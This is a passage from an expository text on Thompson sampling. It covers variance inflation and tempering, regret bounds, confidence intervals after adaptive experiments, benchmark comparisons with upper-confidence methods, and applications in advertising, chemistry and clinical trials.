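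### When inflation is unnecessary

Both traps include a choice that gives no information. Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke (2025), in *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)*, study sets of options without such traps. They assume that the set is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, it has no corners and no flat faces) and that the origin lies inside it. A ball is the simplest case. They prove that, for these sets, ordinary Thompson sampling has regret of order $d\sqrt T\ln T$, which is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

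If the options form a ball of radius 1, the best option points in the same direction as the unknown weights. Every change in the draw's direction therefore changes the chosen option, so the laboratory's tests spread out around its current estimate. If the weights have length 1, an error of 0.1 radians causes a loss of only $1-\cos0.1$, or about 0.005, and halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter. Proofs based on optimism use only the information from optimistic rounds. Abeille and colleagues instead track how much the laboratory learns from an average draw, including draws that are too low, and how this reduces the loss in later rounds.

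Symmetry gives another reason to expect this result. Russo and Van Roy consider a ball of options with weights uniformly distributed on a sphere. Rotating this problem leaves it essentially unchanged, so the regret is the same for every direction of the weights, and the worst case equals the Bayesian average. The theorem by Abeille and colleagues also covers stretched balls and other rounded shapes, but not finite lists or shapes with flat faces, such as the factory's set of production plans.

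Hamidi and Bayati have a partial remedy for other cases. A constant multiplier is enough if the laboratory's uncertainty is similar in all directions and the set of options changes so that the best one points in varied directions. They simulated 50 unknown weights with 100 random options in each round, using a multiplier of 5 when the uncertainty was fairly even and the full inflation otherwise. This version performed much more like the ordinary rule than like the fully inflated one.

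So Thompson sampling needs inflation, or some other change that adds optimism, for a guarantee that covers every linear problem, but not when the set of options is rounded or is a short list of independent options.

### Tempering the posterior

Two papers from 2026 describe variance inflation, which looks arbitrary from a Bayesian point of view, as a form of tempering. The experimenter raises the likelihood of the data to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule, which gives a fractional posterior. For example, advert 3 had 2 clicks in 5 showings and a Beta(3, 4) posterior. With $\alpha=1/2$, the site counts this as 1 click in 2.5 showings, so the posterior becomes Beta(2, 2.5) and its standard deviation rises from 0.17 to 0.21. With plenty of data, tempering multiplies the variance by about $1/\alpha$.

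Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling*, take $\alpha=1/d$, so each result counts as only $1/d$ of a result. They prove a regret bound of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt T\ln T$, the same rate as before apart from logarithms. Earlier proofs relied on the formula for a normal distribution, but theirs also covers many other priors and reward distributions, including those for clicks. For linear models with normal noise, the rule is the same as ordinary variance inflation, so it is not new.

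They also show that this much tempering can actually increase regret by the extra factor. Suppose a machine has 100 settings, each anywhere from −1 to 1, and raising any setting by 1 changes the reward by 0.01 in an unknown direction. The best possible reward is 1. After a million rounds with noise variance 1, an ordinary posterior could have a standard deviation as small as 0.001 for each effect, and its draws would almost always have the correct signs. With $\alpha=1/100$ the standard deviation is at least 0.01, as large as the effect itself. More than 10% of the signs in a typical draw are then wrong, which puts the reward at least 0.2 per round below the best possible.

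This lower limit applies to heavily tempered rules, not to the ordinary rule, which might do much better in this example. Jaiswal and colleagues' upper bound grows exponentially with $d$ if $\alpha$ stays fixed, but that may be a weakness of the proof rather than of the rule. They also mention two other rules that reach the rate $d\sqrt T$. One switches between Thompson sampling and an upper-confidence method, depending on the data. The other, Tong Zhang's "Feel-Good" Thompson sampling, changes the likelihood to favour models that predict high rewards.

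### Gaussian processes

In 2017 Sayak Ray Chowdhury and Aditya Gopalan proved regret bounds for Gaussian-process methods on functions of limited roughness. Up to logarithmic factors, the bounds are of order $\gamma_T\sqrt T$ for a version of GP-UCB and $\gamma_T\sqrt{dT}$ for GP-TS with inflated variance, where $\gamma_T$ is the maximum information gain. Both are larger than the Bayesian rate of $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ because the confidence multiplier and the inflation both grow roughly like $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$.

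The additional $\sqrt d$ for GP-TS comes from a grid in the proof. To bound a whole random function at once, Chowdhury and Gopalan replace the search region with a grid that becomes finer over time. The number of grid points grows exponentially with $d$, and the largest deviation among them grows with the square root of the logarithm of that number, which contributes the $\sqrt d$. For a linear kernel, $\gamma_T$ is of order $d\ln T$, so the two bounds reduce to the linear-bandit rates $d\sqrt T$ and $d\sqrt{dT}$.

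Roy, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Frequentist Regret Analysis of Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling via Fractional Posteriors*, remove the grid. They show that inflated GP-TS is the same as sampling from a fractional posterior, and they bound its expected regret directly. For the squared exponential kernel, their bound is of order $\sqrt T(\ln T)^{d+1}$. For Matérn kernels the rate is much worse. The table gives the exponent of $T$ for $\nu=2.5$, next to the smallest exponent that any method can guarantee for the whole class of functions:

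| Inputs | Best possible exponent | Exponent proved for inflated GP-TS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 1.05 |

Regret grows at most linearly in $T$, so the bound for six inputs gives no information. In general, the bound is useful only if $d < 2\nu$. Roy and colleagues cite earlier work as showing that GP-UCB and GP-TS both achieve the best possible exponent, but neither their own theorem nor Chowdhury and Gopalan's gives that exponent for Matérn kernels.

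These upper bounds are for the inflated rule, so they don't show whether GP-TS needs inflation on a smooth, continuous problem. The linear traps are Gaussian-process problems with a linear kernel, so ordinary GP-TS can't have a good guarantee that holds for every kernel.

### A wrong prior

Russo and Van Roy give a bound for a less extreme case, in which nature draws the function from one prior and the laboratory uses another. Let $C$ be the largest value, over all possible functions, of the true prior density divided by the assumed one. Then

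$$\text{average regret under the true prior}\le C\times\text{average regret under the assumed prior}.$$

In both averages, the experimenter chooses points using the assumed prior. The result follows because regret is never negative and the true prior gives each function at most $C$ times the weight the assumed prior does.

Suppose the website assumes uniform priors for its three click probabilities, but the true probabilities come from a Beta(2, 2) distribution, which favours values near 1/2. Its density is $6p(1-p)$, with a maximum of 1.5. For three independent adverts, $C$ is $1.5^3$, or about 3.4, so the earlier bound of 128 lost clicks over 10,000 visitors rises to about 430.

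With 20 adverts, $C$ is $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300, and the bound is far more than 10,000 clicks, so the guarantee is worthless even though the mistake about each advert is the same. If the site instead assumed Beta(2, 2) and the truth were uniform, $C$ would be infinite, because the assumed density falls to zero at 0 and 1. A prior that is too wide is therefore safer than one that is too narrow. For a Gaussian process on a continuous region, even a wide prior doesn't help, because $C$ is infinite if the assumed variance is wrong by any constant factor.

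The same inequality gives a frequentist bound when there are only a few possible functions. In the earlier medical example, the new treatment was better with prior probability 0.4, and the doctors expected to lose at most 26 cures over 1,000 patients. If the new treatment really is better, the true prior puts all its weight on that case, so $C=1/0.4$ and the expected loss is at most 65 cures. With a continuous prior, each function has prior probability zero, so this method fails.

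### Confidence intervals after the experiment

After an experiment, people often want to know how good each option is, with a margin of error. The ordinary 95% confidence interval is the observed average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It can be wrong after Thompson sampling, because the rewards affect how many times the experimenter tries each option.

Yan and Zhong (2026), in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, explain the problem with two equally good options and noise variance 1. Let $N_1$ and $N_2$ be the numbers of tries so far, with total $t$, and let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be the errors of the two averages, measured in standard errors. The next try goes to option 1 with probability

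$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{N_2}{t}}\,W_1-\sqrt{\frac{N_1}{t}}\,W_2\right).$$

If both options have been tried equally often, with $W_1=1$ and $W_2=-1$, this probability is 92%. The errors $W_1$ and $W_2$ don't shrink as the experiment goes on, so luck continues to affect the allocation. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (Halder, Pan and Khamaru, 2025) simulated 10,000 experiments of 10,000 rounds with two equal options. Option 1's share of the rounds was spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 across experiments.

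An option with unlucky early results gets few further tries, so its average stays low, while an option with lucky early results gets many more, which bring its average back towards the truth. The averages are therefore too low more often than too high. For two tied options, Han finds that the middle 95% of standardised errors runs from −2.57 to 1.90, instead of −1.96 to 1.96. Judging by the other quantiles Han reports, an ordinary 95% interval contains the true mean only about 90% of the time.

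Han's quantiles allow a correction without changing the experiment. The interval should run from 1.90 standard errors below the average to 2.57 above it. (Han's printed formula swaps these numbers, but the longer side has to be above the average because the average tends to be too low.) The correction depends on how many options tie for the best, which the experimenter usually doesn't know. Han proves that if a single option is the best, the numbers of tries settle down and ordinary intervals are valid for every option in the limit. In a finite experiment, two nearly equal options can still cause the same trouble as a tie.

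Upper-confidence methods avoid the problem if their bonus, measured in standard errors, grows with the length of the experiment. Halder and colleagues explain that the usual bonus for $T$ rounds is $\sqrt{2\ln T}$ standard errors, whereas the error of an average rarely exceeds about $\sqrt{2\ln\ln T}$ standard errors. For 10,000 rounds these are 4.3 and 2.1. In the long run the bonus becomes much larger than the noise, and tied options get equal numbers of tries. Han notes that rules whose bonus is a fixed number of standard errors can be as unstable as Thompson sampling.

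Halder and colleagues repair Thompson sampling by multiplying the posterior variance by a slowly growing factor. This divides the expression inside $\Phi$ by the factor's square root. With a factor of 10, the 92% in the example falls to 67%, so luck has much less influence. They tested this on four options with means 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, using 10,000 rounds and a factor of about 9.7. Ordinary intervals had close to the correct coverage at every level from 75% to 99%. Their theorem applies only when at most two options tie for the best.

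Yan and Zhong extend the result to any number of ties and prove it for any factor that grows without limit, as long as it doesn't grow almost as fast as $T$. They also analyse a hybrid rule that keeps the ordinary variance but adds an upper-confidence bonus to each draw. Both rules give tied options equal shares in the limit.

The theorem is not a guide to choosing the factor in a real experiment. It permits $\ln\ln\ln T$, for example, which is only 0.8 for 10,000 rounds and would narrow the posterior. In simulations with six options, three of them tied, Yan and Zhong found that $(1+\ln\ln T)^2$, which is about 10 for 10,000 rounds, gave nearly correct 95% intervals. Larger factors improved the intervals little and increased regret.

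The extra regret comes from trying inferior options more often. With a factor of 10, the limiting formula gives about 550 tries in 10,000 rounds for an option that is worse by 0.5, compared with 74 for ordinary Thompson sampling. The expected loss from that option rises from 37 to about 280. In Yan and Zhong's simulations, regret increased less than their upper bounds suggest, but ordinary Thompson sampling still had the lowest regret.

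## Simulations, benchmarks and live use

The regret on a particular problem can be far below the upper bound that a regret theorem gives, so researchers run the rules to see how they perform. Because they choose the objective function in a simulation, they know its optimum and can compute the regret exactly.

### A linear test with 100 options

Russo and Van Roy compared Thompson sampling with three upper-confidence methods on a linear problem. Each of 100 options has 10 features, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them. The 10 weights are unknown and drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 10. Each reward also has normal noise with variance 1. With Russo and Van Roy's feature values, the options' mean rewards have a standard deviation of about 1.8, so even one trial provides a fair amount of information about an option. They simulated 5,000 such problems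 for 1,000 rounds each.

| Rule | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Upper-confidence method with a general bound for linear models | 339.7 |
| GP-UCB with its theoretical multiplier | 198.7 |
| Thompson sampling | 97.5 |
| Upper-confidence method with a multiplier tuned on these problems | 68.9 |

Choosing options at random would lose more than 4,000, so all four rules learn quickly.

Russo and Van Roy improved the results of the first two methods by setting the permitted failure probability of their confidence bounds to 1, which makes the bounds narrower but gives up the guarantee. For the general linear method, they also tuned another setting and supplied the true length of the weight vector, which a real experimenter would not know. This method still had 3.5 times the regret of Thompson sampling.

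The last row uses the usual GP-UCB score, with the multiplier chosen to minimise average regret rather than taken from the theory. Its average regret was 29% below Thompson sampling's. So the other two methods did badly because their bounds were too loose, not because optimism is a poor way to explore.

Such tuning is seldom possible in a real experiment, which gets only one attempt. A laboratory could instead draw artificial alloys from its prior, simulate the search on each, and keep the multiplier that worked best. That requires a prior that resembles the real alloy and a number of tests fixed in advance. Thompson sampling also needs such a prior, but it can be used without fixing the number of tests in advance.

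Thompson sampling also had an advantage in the simulation, because the true weights were drawn from the prior it used. Even with a correct prior, it is not the best possible rule. In simulations by Qu and colleagues, another policy had substantially lower regret.

### Simulated clicks

*An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling* (Chapelle and Li, 2011), which helped revive the method, began with simulations of yes/no rewards with 10 or 100 options. The best option had a success probability of 0.5, and the others all had 0.4 in some simulations and 0.48 in the rest. Thompson sampling started from uniform priors, under which such a tight cluster of probabilities would be very unlikely.

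In Chapelle and Li's simulations, Thompson sampling had lower regret than the upper-confidence method, and its regret grew at close to the Lai–Robbins rate. The upper-confidence method used a tight confidence bound for yes/no rewards, and the other bounds they tried, including the classic formula from 2002, gave higher regret. Thompson sampling also had lower regret when the success probabilities were 0.1 and 0.08, much further from the prior mean of 0.5.

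They then narrowed the posterior before each draw, the opposite of variance inflation. Doubling both parameters turns advert 3's Beta(3, 4) posterior into Beta(6, 8), which has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.13 instead of 0.17. The narrower posteriors often lowered regret, but some runs had very high regret. In long enough experiments, those runs raised the average regret above that of the ordinary rule. This fits the theory for a fixed function, in which a wider posterior protects against rare failures.

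### Results that arrive late

A busy website may collect clicks for minutes or hours before it updates its model. Chapelle and Li simulated this delay with ten items whose success probabilities came from a Beta(4, 4) distribution. At each step, a new item replaced one of the ten with probability 0.001, so there was always more to learn. The table gives the regret after a million steps, averaged over 100 runs.

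| Steps between updates | Upper-confidence method | Thompson sampling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,145 | 9,105 | 2.65 |
| 10 | 25,662 | 9,049 | 2.84 |
| 100 | 37,141 | 11,550 | 3.22 |
| 1,000 | 226,220 | 59,256 | 3.82 |

When updates come only every 1,000 visitors, the upper-confidence method shows all 1,000 the same item, even if it is a new item that turns out to be poor. Thompson sampling takes a fresh draw from the posterior for each visitor, so it spreads its choices over several items.

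Most of the gap would exist even without delay. When results arrived immediately, the upper-confidence method had 2.65 times the regret of Thompson sampling. If delay had increased both methods' regret by the same proportion, the upper-confidence method's regret in the last row would have been about 157,000 instead of 226,000.

Chapelle and Li also did not correct for pending results. A site could reduce an item's uncertainty as soon as it shows the item, as the laboratory did when it used an upper-confidence method to fill five furnaces. Blanchet, Xu and Zhou (2020), in *Delay-Adaptive Learning in Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits*, adapted both Thompson sampling and the upper-confidence method to random delays, proved regret bounds for each, and concluded that both can be made robust. The delay test therefore shows a weakness of the uncorrected upper-confidence method, which is still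 the version a programmer would write first.

### Adverts and news from real logs

Chapelle and Li's next test used real web pages, visitors and adverts, but simulated clicks. They fitted a click model to real data, altered its weights somewhat, and used the altered model to generate the clicks. The test covered four days, with about 13,000 page views an hour. There were 66,373 adverts, and more than 514 were available for half of the page views. Every rule used the same statistical model, updated once an hour, so the rules differed only in how they chose an advert.

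| Rule | Settings tried | Regret (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling, standard deviations multiplied by | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 4.45, 3.72, 3.81 |
| Upper-confidence method, multiplier | 0.5, 1, 2 | 4.99, 4.22, 4.14 |
| Highest estimate, with a random advert in a fraction of cases | 0.5%, 1%, 2% | 5.05, 4.98, 5.22 |
| Highest estimate always | – | 5.00 |
| Random advert always | – | 31.95 |

Ordinary Thompson sampling, with a factor of 1, had lower regret than the upper-confidence method at any of the three multipliers. But the upper-confidence results were still improving as the multiplier rose to 2, the largest value tried, so a larger one might have narrowed the gap.

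The greedy rule did surprisingly well. Chapelle and Li suggest that the changing visitors and pages cause some exploration even without an exploration rule, because the advert with the highest estimate differs from one page view to the next and the site therefore gathers data on many adverts. That leaves little for an exploration rule to improve. Switching from random adverts to the greedy rule cut regret by 27 percentage points, and switching from the greedy rule to the best version of Thompson sampling cut it by another 1.3.

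For their last test they had real clicks. Yahoo's front page recommended one news article to each visitor from a pool of about 20. During seven days in June 2009, the site showed a random fraction of visitors an article picked uniformly at random, and it logged 34 million such visits. To evaluate a rule on this log, one replays it:

1. Take the next visit and let the rule choose an article for that visitor.
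2. If the rule's choice is the article that the visitor actually saw, count the click or non-click and add it to the rule's data.
3. Otherwise, discard the visit.

With 20 articles, about one visit in 20 is kept, or about 1.7 million in all. Because Yahoo had picked the articles at random, the kept visits are a fair sample of what would have happened under the rule. The method fails with hundreds of adverts per page because almost no visits would match, so Chapelle and Li had to simulate the clicks in the advertising test.

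They replayed the log with updates every 10, 30 and 60 minutes. The upper-confidence method did well with the shortest delay, but its click rate fell sharply as the delay grew, and Thompson sampling was significantly better with a 60-minute delay. The clicks came from real people, but neither rule chose the recommendations they saw. A replay also cannot show how visitors would have reacted to a site that learned, such as whether they would have returned more often.

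### Parallel tests

In Gaussian-process benchmarks, researchers usually report simple regret, which is the gap between the optimum and the best point found so far. This measure suits a laboratory that only wants one good recipe. A bad test uses up part of the budget but doesn't increase simple regret, so a rule can do well on simple regret and badly on total regret, or the reverse.

Kandasamy and colleagues measured simple regret against time instead of the number of tests. Suppose five furnaces each take a day per test on average, with exponentially distributed times. If the laboratory waits for all five before reloading, the slowest takes 2.3 days on average, and the laboratory completes about 2.2 tests a day. If it reloads each furnace as soon as it is free, it completes five a day. Each choice then uses slightly less information, but the laboratory makes more than twice as many choices.

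In simulations with standard test functions, noise and random test times, Thompson sampling with immediate reloading was the best method on every problem except the Park2 function, where all the methods with immediate reloading did about equally well. The competitors included expected improvement and two upper-confidence methods that also reloaded immediately. Thompson sampling's advantage grew with the number of parallel workers, especially beyond 20.

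They also tuned a small image-recognition network. The inputs were the sizes of its six layers, and the objective function was its accuracy on images held back from training. Each method had four graphics processors for two hours, and one training run took between 4 and 16 minutes. Thompson sampling with immediate reloading found the highest accuracy. Kandasamy and colleagues then trained each method's chosen network for longer and measured it on fresh images:

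| Method | Reloading | Training runs in two hours | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | immediate | 80–88 | about 80% |
| Expected improvement | immediate | 83–92 | about 80% |
| Thompson sampling | all together | 56–68 | 77.2% |
| Random search | immediate | 93–105 | 76.1% |
| Upper-confidence method | all together | 56–68 | 74.4% |

Thompson sampling and expected improvement tied for the best result. Random search that gave each processor a new point as soon as it finished did better than an upper-confidence method that waited for the slowest processor, so keeping the processors busy mattered about as much as choosing points by a good rule. The comparison had only nine repetitions, and random search's results varied by nearly two percentage points, so the small differences in the lower half of the table mean little.

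### Few inputs and many inputs

De Ath, Everson and Fieldsend (2020) argue in *Asynchronous ε-Greedy Bayesian Optimisation* that Thompson sampling explores too little when there are up to about four inputs and too much when there are many.

With few inputs, a few dozen tests determine the function closely, so the posterior draws look almost like the posterior mean and the laboratory keeps testing near its current best recipe. This is sensible if the model is right, because little uncertainty remains, but harmful if the model is overconfident. It is also wasteful when performance is measured by simple regret, because retesting a recipe known to be good rarely leads to a better one.

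Thompson sampling has trouble with many inputs because points lie farther apart as inputs are added. Suppose each input runs from 0 to 1 and the kernel is squared exponential with a lengthscale of 0.5. The average squared distance between two random points is $d/6$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. At that distance the correlation is 0.51 with two inputs but only about 0.001 with 20. With 20 inputs, thirty tests therefore give almost no information about most of the search region. A posterior draw there is practically a draw from the prior, and its peak could be anywhere, so Thompson sampling amounts to random search.

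GP-UCB has a related problem. Nearly all untested points have the same mean and standard deviation, so a large multiplier on the standard deviation makes them outscore the recipes near the best result. A small multiplier keeps the search close to that result. Thompson sampling has no such multiplier, but the laboratory can narrow the posterior to similar effect.

Part of the problem is the lengthscale assumed in the model. Raising it to 1.58 brings the correlation in the 20-input example back up to 0.51. In 2024 Carl Hvarfner and colleagues showed that ordinary Bayesian optimisation works far better with many inputs if the assumed lengthscale grows with the square root of the number of inputs. Another remedy is to restrict the search. TuRBO, a method David Eriksson and colleagues published in 2019, maximises each posterior draw only within a box around the best point so far, so the search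 cannot jump to a remote corner. The box grows after a run of successes and shrinks after a run of failures.

De Ath and colleagues choose the next point by the greedy rule, by Thompson sampling, or at random from the points that no other point beats on both mean and standard deviation. That set contains every upper-confidence choice, whatever the multiplier. Thompson sampling and the random picks together make up a share $2/\sqrt d$ of the choices, capped at 1, where $d$ is the number of inputs, and each accounts for half of that share. With four inputs, half the choices come from Thompson sampling, half are random picks from the set, and none are greedy. With 16 inputs, half are greedy and a quarter come from Thompson sampling.

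They tested the mixture on 15 standard functions, three problems of tuning learning algorithms and two robot-pushing tasks. It generally did better than existing methods for parallel tests, most clearly on the standard functions and the tuning problems. It also did better than each of its components alone, including Thompson sampling. Reducing the exploratory share in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$ worked better than reducing it faster or more slowly.

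Thompson sampling came first on both 16-input functions in the rootfinding results, which seems at odds with the claim that it explores too much when there are many inputs. But those runs lasted 800 rounds, and the draws did not follow the Gaussian-process prior.

The methods rank differently across these benchmarks, depending on the number of inputs, the length of the run, how the draws are computed, and whether anyone has tuned the multiplier. Takeno and Iwazaki wrote in 2026 that GP-TS often performs very well in practice, and that GP-UCB often depends on a carefully tuned multiplier to which its guarantees do not apply. GP-UCB's theorem and its best benchmark results therefore often apply to different algorithms.

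### On live websites

Advertising was an early commercial use. In 2010 Thore Graepel and colleagues described the system that predicted click rates for adverts on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The system kept a normal distribution for every weight in its model, so a posterior draw took little extra computation. Chapelle and Li cite the paper among the promising early results for Thompson sampling, but its experiments tested the accuracy of the click predictions and do not show how much the exploration rule contributed.

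Amazon later designed a promotional message with a bandit method, described by Hill and colleagues (2017) in *An efficient bandit algorithm for real-time multivariate optimization*. The message had five parts to vary, which gave 48 possible layouts, and they calculated that a conventional test would take 66 days. The parts can interact, since a headline may work well with one picture and badly with another, so the model has one effect for each version of a part and one for each pair of versions. This takes 21 numbers instead of 48, and every visitor helps to estimate the value of many layouts. For each posterior draw of these effects, the site searches for the best layout by hill climbing, changing one part at a time.

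After one week, the conversion rate (the share of visitors who took up the offer) was 21% above the median layout's. This figure is less impressive than it looks, because the winner of a conventional 66-day test would probably also have beaten the median layout by a wide margin. The bandit's advantage was that it achieved this gain in a week and showed fewer people the weaker layouts in the meantime.

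A large retail bank ran a field experiment in which an adaptive policy distributed more than 750 million advert impressions over two months, alongside a control policy. The adaptive policy raised the rate at which the bank gained customers by 8%, at no additional cost. But the researchers used simulations, based on the experiment's data, to compare different allocation rules.

Not all recent deployments use Thompson sampling. The American retailer Target arranges its product pages with LinUCB, an upper-confidence method for linear models. *What If Your Page Layout Could Learn?* (Eisinger, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, in which each option is a row of recommended products. The model uses features of the item and the visitor to predict how well each row will do, and 95% of its decisions take less than 25 milliseconds. Compared with a fixed layout, click rates rose by a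 statistically significant amount, and visitors put more items in their baskets. Target estimates the extra demand at $50 million.

Amazon's payments division also chose LinUCB. Le Fil IA's *Améliorer la conversion à chaque étape du tunnel d'acquisition* (2026), an AI-written French summary of a post on Amazon's machine-learning blog, describes a seven-week test on product sign-up pages. In one group of customers, the final conversion rate rose by a high single-digit percentage relative to the existing pages. It did not improve in another group, and Amazon's team blamed the available messages rather than the algorithm.

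According to Le Fil IA, the team preferred an upper-confidence rule partly because it is easier to audit. The same data always lead to the same choice, and an employee can point to a score to explain it. A company that uses Thompson sampling can make its choices reproducible by storing the random numbers, but a regulator or manager would find "the draw for this message was higher" a less satisfying explanation.

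Randomness also lets an analyst reweight the log later to estimate how a different policy would have done, provided the site records the probability of each choice. A message that had a 10% chance of being shown, for instance, would count ten times. Under a deterministic rule, the log contains no evidence about how a visitor would have responded to the messages the site did not choose, because those messages had no chance of being shown.

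### What a direct comparison would take

None of these companies reported splitting its live traffic between Thompson sampling and an upper-confidence rule. Target and Amazon's payments team each compared a whole learning system with existing pages. Their results show that personalised pages can beat fixed ones, but the greedy rule might have produced most of the gain, as it did in Chapelle and Li's advertising test.

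For a fair test, a site would have to assign visitors to the two rules at random, give both rules the same statistical model, and keep their data separate. If the rules shared data, each would benefit from the other's exploration, and a rule that never explored could look excellent.

The difference to be detected is also small. If one rule leads to clicks on 5.00% of visits and the other on 5.05%, the site needs about three million visits for each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A large retailer has that much traffic, but choosing the better rule would bring only 1% more clicks. New messages or better features would often bring more.

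### Searching chemical libraries

Chemists use Thompson sampling to search catalogues of molecules that suppliers could make on request. Predicting how well one molecule will fit a target protein takes seconds or minutes, which is too slow to repeat for every molecule in a catalogue of billions.

In 2024, Kathryn Klarich and colleagues described a method that searches a library of molecules without listing them. Each molecule combines two or three building blocks, and the method keeps a posterior for each block, based on the scores of the molecules that contained it. In each round it draws one value per block, picks the block with the highest draw for each position, scores the resulting molecule and updates the posteriors of its blocks. In a library of 335 million molecules, the method found more than half of the 100 best while scoring less than 1% of the library.

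This method applies Thompson sampling to blocks rather than molecules. A block's posterior describes how well it performs with an average partner, so the method can miss an excellent molecule whose blocks are mediocre on average. But it needs only a few thousand draws per round instead of hundreds of millions.

An upper-confidence method has also done well on this kind of problem. David Graff, Eugene Shakhnovich and Connor Coley reported in 2021 that it found 94.8% of the 50,000 best molecules in a library of 100 million after scoring 2.4% of the library. The greedy rule found 89.3%. These figures cannot be compared with Klarich's because the libraries, models and definitions of success all differed.

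In 2017, José Miguel Hernández-Lobato and colleagues tested Thompson sampling with large parallel batches. On small problems it performed about as well as a batch version of expected improvement. On problems too large for that method, it beat greedy search, greedy search with some random choices, and purely random search. They did not compare it with upper-confidence methods.

In studies like these, someone has usually scored the whole library beforehand, so the researchers know which molecules score best and can count how many of them each rule finds. But the scores are computed, and a molecule with an excellent score may still fail to bind to the protein in a test tube.

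### Clinical trials

Clinical trials can use the posterior probability that a treatment is best in much the way Thompson proposed, but their designers usually soften the rule. One common method is to raise the probabilities to a power below 1 and rescale them. In the earlier example, the new treatment was better with probability 0.76. With a power of 1/2, the next patient receives it with probability

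$$\frac{\sqrt{0.76}}{\sqrt{0.76}+\sqrt{0.24}}\approx0.64.$$

The designers may also split the first patients equally or reserve a fixed share for the standard treatment. All of these measures keep the groups closer in size, which makes the final comparison more precise.

I-SPY 2, an American breast-cancer trial, tests several drugs at once. Within each tumour type, it is more likely to assign patients the drugs that are doing better. In 2016, John Park and colleagues reported the results for one drug, neratinib, which 115 patients had received, while 78 had received the standard treatment. In one tumour type, an estimated 56% of patients given neratinib had no remaining invasive cancer at surgery, compared with 33% of those given the standard treatment. Under the model, neratinib had a 79% chance of success in a later, larger trial for patients with that type.

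A drug trial that assigns patients by Thompson sampling can't show whether more of them would have recovered under an upper-confidence-bound rule, because nobody can treat the same patients again. Designers therefore compare the allocation rules by simulation before the trial starts.

In medicine, one reason to prefer Thompson sampling to an upper-confidence rule is that its random assignments are harder to predict. Between updates, an upper-confidence rule gives every patient of the same type the same treatment, so staff could work out which one comes next. A doctor who doubts that treatment might then hold back the sickest patients, which would make the treatment look better than it is. Under Thompson sampling, staff could still guess the next treatment if the probability of one treatment gets close to 1.

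Changing the split during a trial can also make equally good treatments appear to differ. Suppose two treatments are equally good, but recovery rates rise from 40% in the first half of a trial to 60% in the second because general care improves. The first 100 patients are split equally. The new treatment is then ahead in the posterior by luck, so 80 of the next 100 patients receive it.

| | New treatment | Old treatment |
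|---|---|---|
| First half, 40% recover | 20 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Second half, 60% recover | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 |
| Whole trial | 68 of 130 (52%) | 32 of 70 (46%) |

The new treatment appears six or seven percentage points better only because more of its patients arrived after care had improved. Comparing patients within each period removes this bias, but only 20 patients in the second half received the old treatment, so the comparison is less precise than with an equal split.
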